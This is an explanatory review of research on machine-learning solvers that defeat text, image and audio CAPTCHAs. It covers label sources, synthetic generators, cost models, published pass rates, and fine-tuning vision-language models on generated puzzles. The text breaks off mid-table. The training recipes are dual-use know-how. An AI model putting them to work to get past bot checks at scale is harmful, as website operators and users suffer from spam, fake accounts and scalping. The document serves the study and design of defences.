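# Adaptive attacks on perceptual CAPTCHAs: solvers trained on a defence's own examples, and the countermeasures

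## What perceptual CAPTCHAs test and how an attacker adapts

A CAPTCHA is a test, set and marked by a computer, that is meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The name abbreviates "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". Website operators have used such tests since the late 1990s to stop programs from registering email accounts in bulk, stuffing online polls or buying up tickets. A perceptual CAPTCHA mainly tests the ability to see or hear a signal and requires little knowledge or reasoning. A person reads distorted letters, picks the tiles that show a bus, or types the digits spoken in a noisy recording. A program that answers such challenges is called a solver. How long a perceptual CAPTCHA lasts depends largely on how well it resists a solver trained on examples collected from that same test.

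Yahoo once protected its email registration with a test named EZ-Gimpy. *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs* (Moy, Jones and colleagues, 2004) describes a challenge as a 290-by-80-pixel picture of one distorted word, in a single font, against clutter such as white noise, a grid or swirls. The user had to type the word, which came from a dictionary of 561 words.

Such a test has four parts. The secret answer is the word. The generator is a program that picks the word at random and draws it. The transformation parameters are settings that control how the generator distorts or hides the word, such as how far it bends the letters and how dense it makes the noise. The verifier compares the typed reply with the secret answer and accepts or rejects the reply.

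Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, who coined the term, express the same scheme in symbols in *CAPTCHA* (2003) and call their version PIX. The verifier draws an image i from a distribution I and a transformation t from a distribution T. It sends the user the transformed image t(i) with a list of possible labels, and starts a timer. It accepts if the reply arrives in time and equals λ(i), the label of the original image. The scheme works the same way with sounds or animations.

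### A test defined by a hard problem

Formally, a test V is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions. First, at least a share α of people must pass it with a probability greater than β. Second, there must be a hard AI problem P and a program A such that, if any program B passes V with a probability greater than η, A can solve P by using B as a component. B's running time counts as part of A's. This kind of argument, which cryptographers call a reduction, turns any break of the test into a solution of the problem.

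In this definition, an AI problem consists of a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the right answer to each. Some fraction of people must be able to find those answers. A program solves the problem to degree (δ, τ) if it answers correctly with probability at least δ in time at most τ. The problem is hard if no current program does this and AI researchers agree that one would be difficult to find.

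So a problem counts as hard if experts at the time consider it hard. Von Ahn and colleagues saw no way to avoid relying on opinion, since the human brain, considered as a program, passes the test, and nobody can prove that no other program will. They also expected their hard problems to be solved eventually, but thought this would matter less for a CAPTCHA than for a cipher. An encrypted message may have to stay secret for years, whereas a challenge only has to resist solvers for the short time the user has to answer it, and the operator can switch to another problem when a new solver appears.

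If people pass a CAPTCHA more often than programs do, the operator can widen the gap by requiring several correct answers in a row. A solver that passes one challenge in ten passes two in a row only once in a hundred. Repetition doesn't help if programs already do better than people. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment, published by Google in 2014, in which people read 33% of Google's most distorted text challenges and the machine read 99.8%. Requiring two such words in a row would have shut out more people and almost no machines.

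### What "public" means

The P in CAPTCHA stands for "public", which means that the test's code and data should be open to everyone, so an attacker may know exactly how it works. Only the random choices behind each challenge stay secret. Von Ahn and colleagues give the example of a test that draws its questions from a secret book. Such a test might well separate people from programs, but it does not qualify as a CAPTCHA because anybody who got hold of the book could pass it without any progress in AI.

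Later work made clear that an open CAPTCHA generator can supply training data for machine learning. Anyone can run the generator, and each run produces an image with its answer, which is a labelled example. Only computing time limits how many examples an attacker can produce.

The opponent in the formal definition is therefore already an adaptive attacker, someone who studies a particular defence and changes the solver to suit it. An off-the-shelf model, a general model not trained on the CAPTCHA in question, is a much weaker opponent. Both standards have existed from the start. Von Ahn and colleagues note that the search engine AltaVista's early test aimed only to defeat off-the-shelf character recognition. Commercial operators seldom publish their generators, so their tests fall short of the strict definition and an attacker has to gather examples some other way.

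### The win-win argument and the narrow solver

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that society gains whether or not a CAPTCHA is broken, because an unbroken one separates people from programs and breaking one solves a useful AI problem. Early evidence supported their argument. In *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, Mori and Malik passed Yahoo's test 92% of the time with general-purpose methods for recognising objects, and they applied the same basic ideas to finding people in images and matching handwritten digits.

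The weakness is that the problem P can be narrow. Under the theorem about PIX, a test built on particular distributions I and T is a CAPTCHA if labelling t(i) is hard for those distributions. A solver that passes has shown only that it can handle that I and T, and it may fail on anything else. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof that a program able to pass Yahoo's test could read text distorted in other ways.

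The solver that Moy and colleagues built for EZ-Gimpy compares each challenge with template images of the 561 words in the test's dictionary. It finds the three most distinctive spots in each template, looks for them in the challenge, and then fits 24 small patches around them, each in 45 stretched or rotated variants. The best-fitting template is the answer. The solver identified 99% of 1,000 test images, taking about 18 seconds for each, but it could not have identified a word missing from the dictionary. The group had to write a different algorithm for Gimpy-r, a sister test with four random letters and 130,321 possible answers. They also applied the template method to matching fingerprints and reported good results.

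*Breaking Visual CAPTCHAs with Naïve Pattern Recognition Algorithms*, by Yan and El Ahmad, describes attacks that seem to have taught AI researchers little, if anything, about vision. The schemes, offered by a public CAPTCHA service, held up well against a high-quality character recognition program, but simple tailored attacks broke them with a success rate of 99% to 100%. The generator distorted each letter but almost always left its pixel count unchanged, so a program could identify most letters by counting their pixels.

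### The attack loop

Counting pixels took human ingenuity. Machine learning replaces most of the ingenuity with a routine:

1. Collect challenges from the test.
2. Obtain labels, that is, the right answer to each.
3. Train a solver on the labelled challenges.
4. Test it on challenges kept out of the training.
5. Repeat with more or better examples if the result is too low, or if the defence changes.

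The pass rate, the share of whole challenges answered correctly, is the important measure in the testing step, because accuracy on single letters overstates a solver's success. A solver that gets each letter right 95% of the time passes only about 81% of four-letter challenges. It is also important to test on images that weren't used in development. The Gimpy-r solver of Moy and colleagues scored 85% on the 564 images they had developed it with and 78% on 736 images that von Ahn supplied for a blind test. They attributed the drop to over-tuning.

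Training adjusts the solver's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives the right answers a higher probability. Few attackers now need to start from random weights, because they can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning needs far fewer examples because the model already recognises edges, letters and common objects.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) further reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. The attacker freezes the model's large weight matrices and, for each one, trains two thin matrices whose product the model adds to the frozen matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and adapters of rank 64, the attacker trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

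In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. They trained only its language part, using rank-64 adapters, and left the image encoder frozen. After training on 12,000 puzzles of 20 types, the model solved 70.5% of fresh puzzles, up from 11.4%.

What a solver learns depends on its training distribution, meaning the range of words, fonts, distortions and noise in its examples and how often each occurs. A test score holds for challenges from that same distribution. If the solver is then used on challenges from a different distribution, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, its pass rate can fall sharply even where a person sees no difference. Distribution shift causes much of the trouble with labels.

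### Where the labels come from

**Human annotation** can label examples from any test that people can pass, but each item adds to the cost. *Reducing the Cost of Breaking Audio CAPTCHAs* attributes the relatively high cost of attacking audio tests to labelling by human experts. Its method cut labelling costs considerably by having the learning program choose which recordings to label and learn partly from unlabelled ones. Services that sell human answers for passing CAPTCHAs could also supply labels.

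Hand labels also limit what the solver can recognise. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, tested an earlier group's classifier for Google's reCAPTCHA, a widely used test in which the user selects the tiles that show a named object. That group had fine-tuned the classifier on 14,000 images in 13 classes. It scored zero on boats, taxis and tractors, which its training had not covered.

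An attacker can get labels for free from the verifier's replies, because an accepted answer is the right label for that picture. If a challenge has six characters with 62 possibilities each, a rejection rules out only one of 57 billion strings. The solver can therefore learn only from challenges it already gets right, which seems like a poor way to learn.

Stark, Hazırbaş and colleagues (2015), in *CAPTCHA Recognition with Active Deep Learning*, found that a solver can improve by training on its own correct answers if the attacker chooses them well. They trained a network on 10,000 labelled images and got an accuracy of 9.6%. They then ran it on 50,000 new images and kept the 5,000 correct answers with the highest uncertainty, measured by how close the second-best prediction for each character came to the best. They added these to the training set, retrained the network, and continued for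 20 rounds. Accuracy rose well above the starting point, and uncertain correct answers improved it more than random or confident ones did. Their task was easier than a real attack because they started with 10,000 labels that an attacker would have to obtain, and because they generated the images themselves, so no operator could notice that about nine in ten early answers were wrong.

**An imitation generator** gives the attacker unlimited labelled examples when the real generator is secret. The attacker writes a program that copies the look of the test and trains a solver on its output. The solver can fail on real challenges if they differ from the imitations, a problem known as distribution shift. Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*. They imitated seven styles of text CAPTCHA and trained one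 network for each. The networks read between 91.0% and 99.9% of fresh images from the imitation generators, but practically none of the 500 real challenges from Wikipedia and 500 from Facebook that the group labelled by hand.

Even tiny differences from the real tests could lower recognition. In the Wikipedia style, changing the letter spacing by one pixel lowered it from 93.6% to 65.2%, and adding faint noise to each pixel lowered it to 24.0%. To make the network handle a wider range of images, Le and colleagues added random elastic distortions until the generator's output varied more than the real tests did. Recognition of real challenges rose to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for Facebook. They still consider samples from the true generator better training data than even hand-labelled real challenges. An operator that follows the "public" requirement strictly gives attackers access to those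 samples.

Recent work relies heavily on generated challenges. *CaptchaMind (2026)* includes 16,000 program-generated challenges in eight categories, with annotations of the relevant image regions. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents (2026)*, which trains models that operate a computer through screenshots, clicks and typing, reports that training on generated challenges transfers usefully to benchmarks of real ones without further training.

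**A stronger model can act as teacher**, labelling the training images in place of a person. Salman and Bicakci pair the fast classifier, which needs about 4 milliseconds per tile, with a VLM that needs 225 milliseconds, and train the classifier on the VLM's answers. On the three missing classes, the VLM correctly labelled every boat and tractor and 23 of 28 taxis, and the wrong labels were left in. After training on ten taxi images, roughly what two puzzles yield, the classifier recognised 96% of taxis. With the handful of boat images available, it recognised only about 48% of boats, probably because a rowboat and a yacht look so different. These percentages are rough because each training run had only five held-out test images, though the results were averaged over ten runs.

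A VLM is useful for labelling a solver's training data only where it is more accurate than the solver. In puzzles that require marking every grid cell an object touches, the VLM located objects less precisely than a mid-sized specialised detector, so Salman and Bicakci did not use it to label those puzzles. The same limit protects, for a while, any test built specifically to defeat general models. If a VLM cannot recognise the hidden shape, it cannot label it, and the attacker must go back to people, the verifier or an imitation generator for labels.

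*CaptchaArena* combines several sources of training data. For most puzzle types, the code that generated the puzzle also computed its answer. Human annotators marked the answers for types that need a precise click or a choice of patches. Zhang and colleagues then ran every solution in a browser and kept only the puzzles whose solution the verifier accepted. They also used a teacher model, but gave it the correct action so that it only had to write out the reasoning.

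### Three claims about failure

A claim that machines fail a CAPTCHA can mean that models fail it without training on it, that they fail it even after training on it, or that no trained solver passes it at a price the attacker will pay. Designers tend to test models without that training, because this takes an afternoon, but operators need to know how much an attacker would have to spend to pass the CAPTCHA with a trained solver.

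Untrained models may fail for reasons other than perception. The untrained model in *CaptchaArena* scored 11.4% overall, but it averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit answers automatically and at most 0.5% on the sixteen that require the solver to press a button. It submitted an answer to only about one puzzle in five. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its main failure was procedural. A designer who saw only the overall score could easily have attributed the failures to the images.

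Showing that trained models fail requires training one and reporting the number of labelled examples it had and its score on unseen challenges. A low score applies only to that model and its training data. For example, Le and colleagues' first trained Wikipedia solver had a pass rate near zero on the real test, and a better set of examples raised the rate to 81%.

Suppose an attempt costs c and the pass rate is p, and the attacker spends F on labels and training for a solver that gets N passes before the defence changes. Each pass costs c/p + F/N. When attempts cost almost nothing, a very low pass rate is enough, which is why the thresholds in the literature look so strict. Le and colleagues cite a 1% recognition rate as enough to call a deployed test broken, and Stark and colleagues cite a design goal under which programs succeed less than 0.01% of the time and people at least 80%.

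For solvers that query a large general model for every challenge, most of the cost is the per-challenge cost c. Salman and Bicakci list two such solvers, one at $2.40 and the other at $3 to $13 per 100 challenges. A small trained classifier runs in milliseconds on the attacker's own hardware, so nearly all of its cost is the upfront cost F. Whether that investment pays off depends on N, the number of passes the attacker gets before the solver's training distribution goes out of date. An operator who changes the transformation on a schedule is trying to keep N small.

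## Training experiments on text, image and audio challenges, 2003 to 2024

The upfront cost of a trained solver depends largely on how many labelled examples it needs. Researchers have published attacks on text, image and audio CAPTCHAs since 2003, and most of the papers report that number along with a success rate. Many of the tests have since changed or disappeared, so their success rates are out of date. The studies still show what made each test difficult and how attackers came to need fewer labelled examples from the test itself.

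### Finding the letters and reading them

Mori and Malik's early attack on Yahoo's test worked by matching shapes, and it solved only 33% of challenges from Gimpy, a harder, related test. *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla and Simard, 2004) applied one general method to six text tests then in use, which had different mixes of warped letters, cluttered backgrounds and crossing lines.

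For each test, Chellapilla and Simard labelled 2,500 challenges by hand. They used 1,600 to train a convolutional neural network, which passes small learned filters over an image, to recognise single letters, and another 400 to tune and test it. They used the remaining 500 to measure segmentation, the step of finding where each letter is. Segmentation involved no learning. They wrote a separate program for each test, using standard image operations such as thickening and then thinning the strokes, which erases thin lines and leaves the letters.

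A solver of this kind must find all the letters and then read each one correctly. If it finds them all with probability s and reads each one with probability r, it passes a challenge of n letters with probability s × rⁿ. The email service Mailblocks used seven-letter challenges, for which the formula gives 0.888 × 0.959⁷, or 66.2%.

| Test | Letters found | Accuracy per letter | Average length | Pass rate |
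|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo (EZ-Gimpy) | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.89% |

Most failures came from segmentation, although most of the programming effort had gone into it. The letters in Google's test often touched and followed a curved line. The network correctly read 89.3% of the letters it received, so with perfect segmentation the solver would have passed about 48% of Google's challenges. Its actual pass rate of 4.89% was still almost 500 times the design goal of 0.01%.

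They give three reasons why finding letters is harder than reading them. The program has to try its recogniser at many positions. It also has to reject everything that is not a letter, and non-letters vary too much for any training set to cover them. Finally, it has to pick the right combination of candidates, and there are 125,970 ways to choose eight letters from twenty candidates. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, a later comparison of people with convolutional networks, assumed the letters had already been found and reported that the networks recognised single characters better than people did.

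Chellapilla and Simard used the finding to design a defence. They scattered arcs among the letters so that a program would mistake pieces of arc for characters. Microsoft used a similar design for Hotmail registration. They expected that any change of font, distortion or arc type would require extensive work from an attacker, which was reasonable while attackers wrote the segmentation step by hand.

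Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, did away with the hand-written step. They worked at Google, and their main aim was to read house numbers in street photographs. Their network takes in the whole image X. One output gives probabilities for the length L of the text, and one further output for each position gives probabilities for the character there. The probability of an answer s₁…sₙ is

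P(s₁…sₙ | X) = P(L = n | X) × P(S₁ = s₁ | X) × … × P(Sₙ = sₙ | X).

Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Nobody marks the characters' positions, so the network has to learn to find them. In an idealised example with the house number 175, the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to length three and to each correct digit, so 175 gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The door's edge looks a little like a fourth digit, but the most probable four-digit answer, 1751, gets only about 1.3%.

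Goodfellow and colleagues trained a similar network on millions of images from the hardest category of distorted text in Google's reCAPTCHA. It correctly read 99.8% of 100,000 test images. Each image held one of the two words in a challenge, so a solver that had to get both right would pass about 99.6% of the time if its errors were independent. An outsider would have struggled to collect as many training images, and the paper does not describe how the group labelled them. They concluded that distorted text alone had lost much of its value as a test, but noted that reCAPTCHA also used other evidence about the user.

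George and colleagues (2017) built assumptions about how contours and surfaces make up a letter into their model, which interprets a crowded image as several overlapping letters. It separates the letters while recognising them, and it can learn their shapes from very few examples. *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2018) quotes the model's pass rates as 66.6% on reCAPTCHA's 2011 text, 57.4% on Yahoo's and 57.1% on PayPal's. The paper also cites an estimate that a convolutional network would need 2.3 million different images to do well on the reCAPTCHA text.

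### Synthetic challenges, then a few hundred real ones

Ye and colleagues kept the convolutional network and replaced most of the real training images with imitations. They attacked 11 text tests that 32 of the 50 most popular websites were using. The defences relied on overlapping, rotated and distorted letters, varied fonts, crossing lines and noisy backgrounds. For each test, the method runs as follows:

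1. **Collect real challenges.** The group gathered 1,500 per test, 500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Three paid annotators labelled each one. Labelling 500 took one person less than two hours.
2. **Build an imitation generator.** A program draws random text with settings for noise, lines, fonts and overlap, and a neural network then adjusts the pixels. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the imitations from the 500 real challenges. The settings and the first network keep changing until the discriminator catches fewer than 5% of the imitations. Two networks trained against each other in this way form a generative adversarial network (GAN). This step took about two days.
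3. **Learn to clean the picture.** The generator can draw the same text with and without clutter. From 20,000 synthetic challenges, another GAN learns to remove backgrounds and lines, fill in hollow letters and widen the gaps between characters.
4. **Train a base solver.** A small convolutional network learns to read 200,000 cleaned synthetic challenges, whose answers the generator already knows.
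5. **Fine-tune on the real challenges.** The early layers of the network keep their weights, because the simple features they detect are useful for any text. The later layers train further on the 500 labelled real challenges, which takes less than five minutes.

The discriminator in step 2 compares pictures without using their answers, so human labels matter only in step 5. The change in pass rate at that step shows the effect of 500 human labels. The rate rose from 7% to 78% on Wikipedia's test, from 4.7% to 44% on Weibo's and from 36.6% to 69.6% on Microsoft's. On Sohu's test it rose only from 83% to 92%, because the solver had already learned most of what it needed from the synthetic challenges. On Google's it rose from 0% to only 3%, because the generator had failed to reproduce Google's changing fonts and 500 examples could not make up for that. Ye and colleagues still count Google's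 test as broken because they use the 1% threshold.

Labels and better imitations can partly replace each other. Le and colleagues reached 81% on Wikipedia's test with imitations alone, close to the 78% that Ye and colleagues got with 500 labels. Ye and colleagues also varied the number of real challenges between 200 and 1,000, and for most tests the pass rate dropped significantly when they used fewer than 400.

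The reported rates are probably somewhat higher than a solver would achieve on a real website. Ye and colleagues kept only challenges on which all three annotators agreed, which removes from the test set the least readable challenges that a real website would also serve.

A separate experiment used another group's generator to test one change to the text at a time, training on 200,000 synthetic challenges for each setting. Rotating the letters by up to 60 degrees left the pass rate above 99%. Waving left it at 98.85% and distortion at 92.9%. Overlapping neighbouring letters reduced it much more, to 65% at 4 pixels of overlap and 25.1% at 10. Finding the letters was still the harder step, as Chellapilla and Simard had found fourteen years earlier. Designers could not increase the overlap much, however, because earlier research had found that more than six pixels makes such text hard for people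 to read.

Twenty volunteers then tried 100 synthetic challenges in six categories. In the hardest category, they read 68.75% correctly and the solver 40%, so people still failed nearly a third of the time. In one category with cluttered backgrounds, people read 91% correctly and the solver 96%. Ye and colleagues suggest dropping such backgrounds because they annoy users and barely hinder the solver.

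### Cats, dogs and street scenes

Asirra, a Microsoft test, showed twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asked the user to pick out the cats. It relied on the two animals being hard for a program to tell apart, and on a collection of three million photographs from the pet-adoption site Petfinder. Its designers, Elson, Douceur and colleagues, reported in *Asirra* that people passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds.

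A solver has to sort all twelve photographs correctly. If it gets each one right with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, its pass rate is a¹². Random guessing gives 0.5¹², or 1 in 4,096. A classifier with 60% accuracy gives 0.6¹², or about 0.2%, which Golle quotes as the designers' estimate for machine-vision attacks. The designers also expected computers to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance. That is lower than the rate for random guessing, so they presumably assumed safeguards beyond a single set of photographs.

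In *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (2008), Golle trained support-vector machines, which learn a boundary between two classes, on the colours and textures of Asirra photographs. He used 8,000 photographs for training and 2,000 for testing. His classifier labelled 82.7% of photographs correctly. For solving a 12-photograph challenge, the formula gives a success rate of 0.827¹² = 10.2%, and Golle reports 10.3%.

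By the same formula, raising the accuracy per photograph from 82.7% to 94.4% would lift the pass rate from about 10% to 50%. People who pass 99.6% of challenges must be getting about 99.97% of single photographs right. Asirra's designers had proposed a partial-credit scheme, but Golle found that it weakened the test considerably, because a classifier with his accuracy gets exactly eleven of the twelve photographs right about 26% of the time. He recommended a kind of rate limit, with which he thought websites could still use Asirra.

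Four years later an attack succeeded without any training photographs from Asirra. Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, in *Cats and Dogs*, wanted to recognise breeds, and collected pictures from pet-lovers' websites, Flickr and Google. The websites' users had supplied the breed names, and annotators checked them and drew a box around each animal's head. From about 3,700 of these pictures the group trained detectors for cat and dog faces. The detectors reached 94.2% on held-out pictures from the same collection and 92.9% on 24,990 photographs from Asirra. An accuracy of 92.9% gives a pass rate of about 41%. (Parkhi and colleagues give 42%, and put Golle's rate at 9.2%, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

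The drop between the two collections is small, whereas Le and colleagues' first text solvers failed almost completely on real challenges. Imitations of drawn text have to match the quirks of one particular generator, but photographs of cats look much alike from one website to another, so an attacker can train on ordinary photographs if the test uses them.

In 2016 a group passed about 71% of the image challenges in Google's reCAPTCHA v2 by sending the pictures to commercial image-labelling services. Google then switched from simple pictures to crowded street scenes, often cutting a single scene into tiles. In *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, Hossen, Tu and colleagues (2021) tested four such services on the new challenges, and the services passed between 19% and 47%. Their own classifier, trained on more than 98,000 images, passed only 21%. It gave each tile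 a single label, which failed when a tile held a car, a traffic light and a sliver of the crosswalk that the challenge asked for.

Hossen and colleagues switched to an object detector, YOLOv3, which draws a box around every object it finds. Their program selected each tile that a matching box touched. They trained one detector on MS COCO, a public collection with 80,000 training images and eight of the relevant classes. A second detector covered eleven classes, including ten that the first lacked. They trained it on 2,100 images from reCAPTCHA and 4,800 from the web, marking the objects by hand. The solver passed 656 of 788 challenges, or 83.25%. Five services that sell human answers passed between 67.2% and 98.2%.

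The classifier was trained on slightly more images than the two detectors combined but passed far fewer challenges, so in this case the form of the labels probably mattered more than their number. The detectors scored only 57.4% and 51.8% on their respective test sets in mean average precision, a standard measure that penalises both missed and wrongly placed objects. Missing a car doesn't change the answer to a challenge if the box around another car covers the same tiles.

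Google had also begun to serve some noisy and distorted pictures. Hossen and colleagues suspected that some contained adversarial perturbations, small changes computed to make a particular model misclassify an image, but could not confirm it. They picked out the 52 worst pictures, in which the detectors found 114 of 203 target objects. After training on copies of their own images with added noise, blur and changed brightness, the detectors found 149. Fine-tuning on 500 noisy pictures from reCAPTCHA raised that to 167, but the number of wrongly named objects grew from 1 to 13. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a few hundred examples were enough to undo most of the effect of the noise.

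Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported that their solver passed reCAPTCHAv2 every time. They fine-tuned YOLOv8 on about 14,000 reCAPTCHA images in 13 classes. A public collection supplied 11,774 of these, already labelled. For the rest, an existing model proposed labels and a person corrected them.

Their classifier ranks the right class first for 82.4% of images, but the solver only has to decide whether each tile shows the target, not name what is on it. It selects any tile to which the classifier gives the target a probability above 0.2, so it may still select a bus that the classifier rates as more likely to be a car. The Asirra formula, which would give a pass rate of only about 17% for nine tiles, therefore does not apply.

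Plesner and colleagues' 100% also measures something different from Hossen and colleagues' 83.25%, because it means that every session ended in a pass, however many challenges that took. In the final set-up the solver needed an average of 2.71 challenges per session and the one human tester needed 3.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since the person also had to solve several, an extra challenge does not prove that the previous answer was wrong. The number of challenges also depended heavily on the browser's history, so it does not measure vision alone. Plesner and colleagues compare their result with 68–71% in earlier work, a range that leaves out Hossen and colleagues' rate.

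Their fine-tuning covered only two of the three challenge types. For the third, which cuts one picture into 16 squares, they used a ready-made model that recognised nine of the 13 classes, and the solver skipped challenges about the other four. Salman and Bicakci later used images of boats, taxis and tractors to show the limits of the fine-tuned classifier, and other researchers used the classifier as the attacker in a simulated arms race.

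### Spoken challenges

Websites added audio CAPTCHAs for people who cannot see the pictures, using background noise to hide spoken digits or words from programs. In *Breaking Audio CAPTCHAs*, Tam, Simsa and colleagues (2008) observed that nobody had formally tested how secure these were. They trained standard classifiers on labelled clips, including one type that gives a new sound the label of the most similar sounds in its training set. Their best accuracy was 71%.

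An audio solver of this period had to find each digit in the recording and then recognise it, much as a text solver did with printed characters. Bursztein and colleagues (2011) attacked tests that left gaps between the spoken digits, including those of Microsoft, Yahoo and eBay. The gaps made the digits easier to separate, as clear spaces do with printed letters. Their program cut a recording into pieces and classified each piece with a model trained on labelled clips, and it broke nearly all the tests they tried.

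By 2017 some attackers no longer needed labelled clips. Solanki and colleagues attacked several popular audio tests with off-the-shelf speech recognition services, and another group's program, unCaptcha, passed more than 85% of Google's audio challenges.

### Labelled examples against success

The table counts only examples from the test under attack, and lists separately whatever else the solver drew on.

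| Study | Test | Labelled examples from the test used in training | Other help | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chellapilla and Simard (2004) | Six text tests | 1,600 challenges per test | Hand-written code to find letters | 4.89–66.2% of challenges |
| Golle (2008) | Asirra | 8,000 photographs | Colour and texture features | 82.7% of photographs; 10.3% of challenges |
| Parkhi and colleagues (2012) | Asirra | None | About 3,700 pet photographs from elsewhere | 92.9% of photographs; about 41% of challenges |
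| Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) | reCAPTCHA text | Millions of word images | None | 99.8% of words |
| George and colleagues (2017) | reCAPTCHA text | Very few | Built-in model of letter shapes | 66.6% of challenges |
| Ye and colleagues (2018) | 11 text tests | 500 challenges per test | 200,000 synthetic challenges per test | 3–92% of challenges |
| Hossen and colleagues (2021) | reCAPTCHA images | 2,100 images | 4,800 web images and MS COCO | 83.25% of challenges |
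| Plesner and colleagues (2024) | reCAPTCHA images | About 14,000 images | Pre-trained YOLOv8 models | 82.4% of images; every session in the end |

The number of examples does not fall steadily over time, but attackers changed what they used in place of labels. In 2004 they wrote new code for each test. Later solvers used programs that generated imitation challenges, or photographs and trained models that other people had made for other purposes. If a defence changes often, an attacker can reuse a general model after each change but has to rewrite hand-made code.

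The table cannot show how many labels a solver needs to reach a given pass rate. Researchers report how many examples they used, which may be far more than they needed. The CAPTCHAs also grew harder between studies, and successes may be counted per word, per challenge or per session. Published attacks overrepresent successes, because failed attacks are harder to publish.

Comparisons on the same test are more informative. On reCAPTCHA's 2011 text, Ye and colleagues passed 87.4% with 500 real challenges, which matched their figure for human accuracy, against 66.6% for George and colleagues' model. The best evidence on the value of labels comes from studies that trained the same solver with and without them, as Ye and colleagues did with 500 real challenges and Hossen and colleagues did with 500 noisy pictures. In both cases, a few hundred labels brought a large gain to a solver that had already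 learned most of what it needed. Some attackers now aim to use no labels. *Robot Visions* (2026) is subtitled "Breaking reCAPTCHA at Zero Cost and Zero Shot", where "zero shot" means without training on examples of the task.

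## Fine-tuning vision-language models on generated challenges

In many newer CAPTCHAs, the user has to drag a piece into a gap, turn a picture or click icons in a given order. A solver has to operate the web page as well as recognise what is on it. A vision-language model can do both, because its text output can specify a click or a keystroke. Several groups have therefore written programs that generate many types of puzzle, and trained such models on the results. If a trained model could also solve types it was not trained on, an operator would gain little by switching to a new type.

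### From general model to specialist

Zhang and colleagues published the most detailed account of this training in September 2026. Their dataset, *CaptchaArena*, holds 50,000 puzzles of 20 types. Each type has 2,100 puzzles for training, 200 for monitoring the training and 200 for the final test.

The work starts with puzzles whose answers are known. For two types, 3D graphics software draws the scene, so the generating code contains every object's position. For most others, the pictures come from an image generator, which does not always follow the prompt. A request for dice that add up to 23 may return dice with a different total. Two of the researchers therefore inspected every generated image, and for the counting puzzles they also worked out the right total by hand. Wrong options come from the same source as the right one and share its style, and the right answer appears about equally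 often in each position, so a solver gains nothing by picking the picture that looks different or always choosing the same position.

Zhang and colleagues check each solution by running it in a browser, and they save a screenshot before every action. This produces a trajectory, a series of screenshots paired with the correct actions. A teacher model writes reasons for the actions, and a second model, from a different company, rejects any that contradict the solution, reveal that the teacher had the answer in advance, or hedge.

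The fine-tuning data came from 12,000 puzzles, 600 of each type, and contained 37,621 single steps. At each step, the model received the screenshot and the instruction and learned to produce the recorded reasoning and action. The model was the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B, and fine-tuning changed only its low-rank adapters. Training took three passes through the data on four GPUs.

In the test, the model receives one screenshot at a time. It can click, type, drag, hold down a button or request a new screenshot, and it has 15 turns. A puzzle counts as solved only if the model submits an answer and the verifier accepts it.

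### Learning the procedure

Fine-tuning raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt from 11.4% to 70.5%, and a further stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 71.7%. Two people who attempted the same 4,000 puzzles through the same interface solved 94.1% of them.

The starting figure was low mainly because the untrained model submitted an answer to only 20.5% of puzzles. The sixteen puzzle types that require the solver to press a button account for about 54 of the 59 points gained from fine-tuning.

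The four types that submit automatically allow a fairer comparison, because the model answered them nearly every time both before and after training. Its average on them rose from 56.6% to 81.8%. Two-thirds of that rise came from Geometry Click, in which the user clicks a named object in a 3D scene. The untrained model clicked somewhere in all 200 scenes and never hit the target. Yet six general GUI agents of about the same size, none trained on these puzzles, hit it at least 78.5% of the time. The objects can't be very hard to see, so the untrained model probably failed to turn what it saw into pixel coordinates.

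Knowing how to operate the page is not enough to reach 70%, however. One of those agents, GUI-Owl, submitted an answer to 83.2% of all puzzles but passed only 34.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 submitted an answer to 99.9% but passed only 49.4%. If the untrained model had matched GUI-Owl, it would have gained about 23 points. That is a crude estimate of how much of the improvement came from learning to operate the page, because the two models differ in other ways. The remaining 36 points or so would then reflect skill at the puzzles themselves, such as comparing candidates or adding up darts.

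Because the image encoder stayed frozen, even that skill came from the language part learning to make better use of features that the encoder already extracted. A challenge whose signal the encoder cannot detect at all, such as a shape visible only in motion, would be a much harder test of the method than any of these 20 types.

### Results by type

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved at the first attempt.

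| Type | Task | Untrained | Fine-tuned | After reinforcement learning | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold Button | Hold a button until a bar fills | 97.5 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Select Animal | Click the named item among six | 0.0 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Misleading Click | Click anywhere except on a character | 93.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
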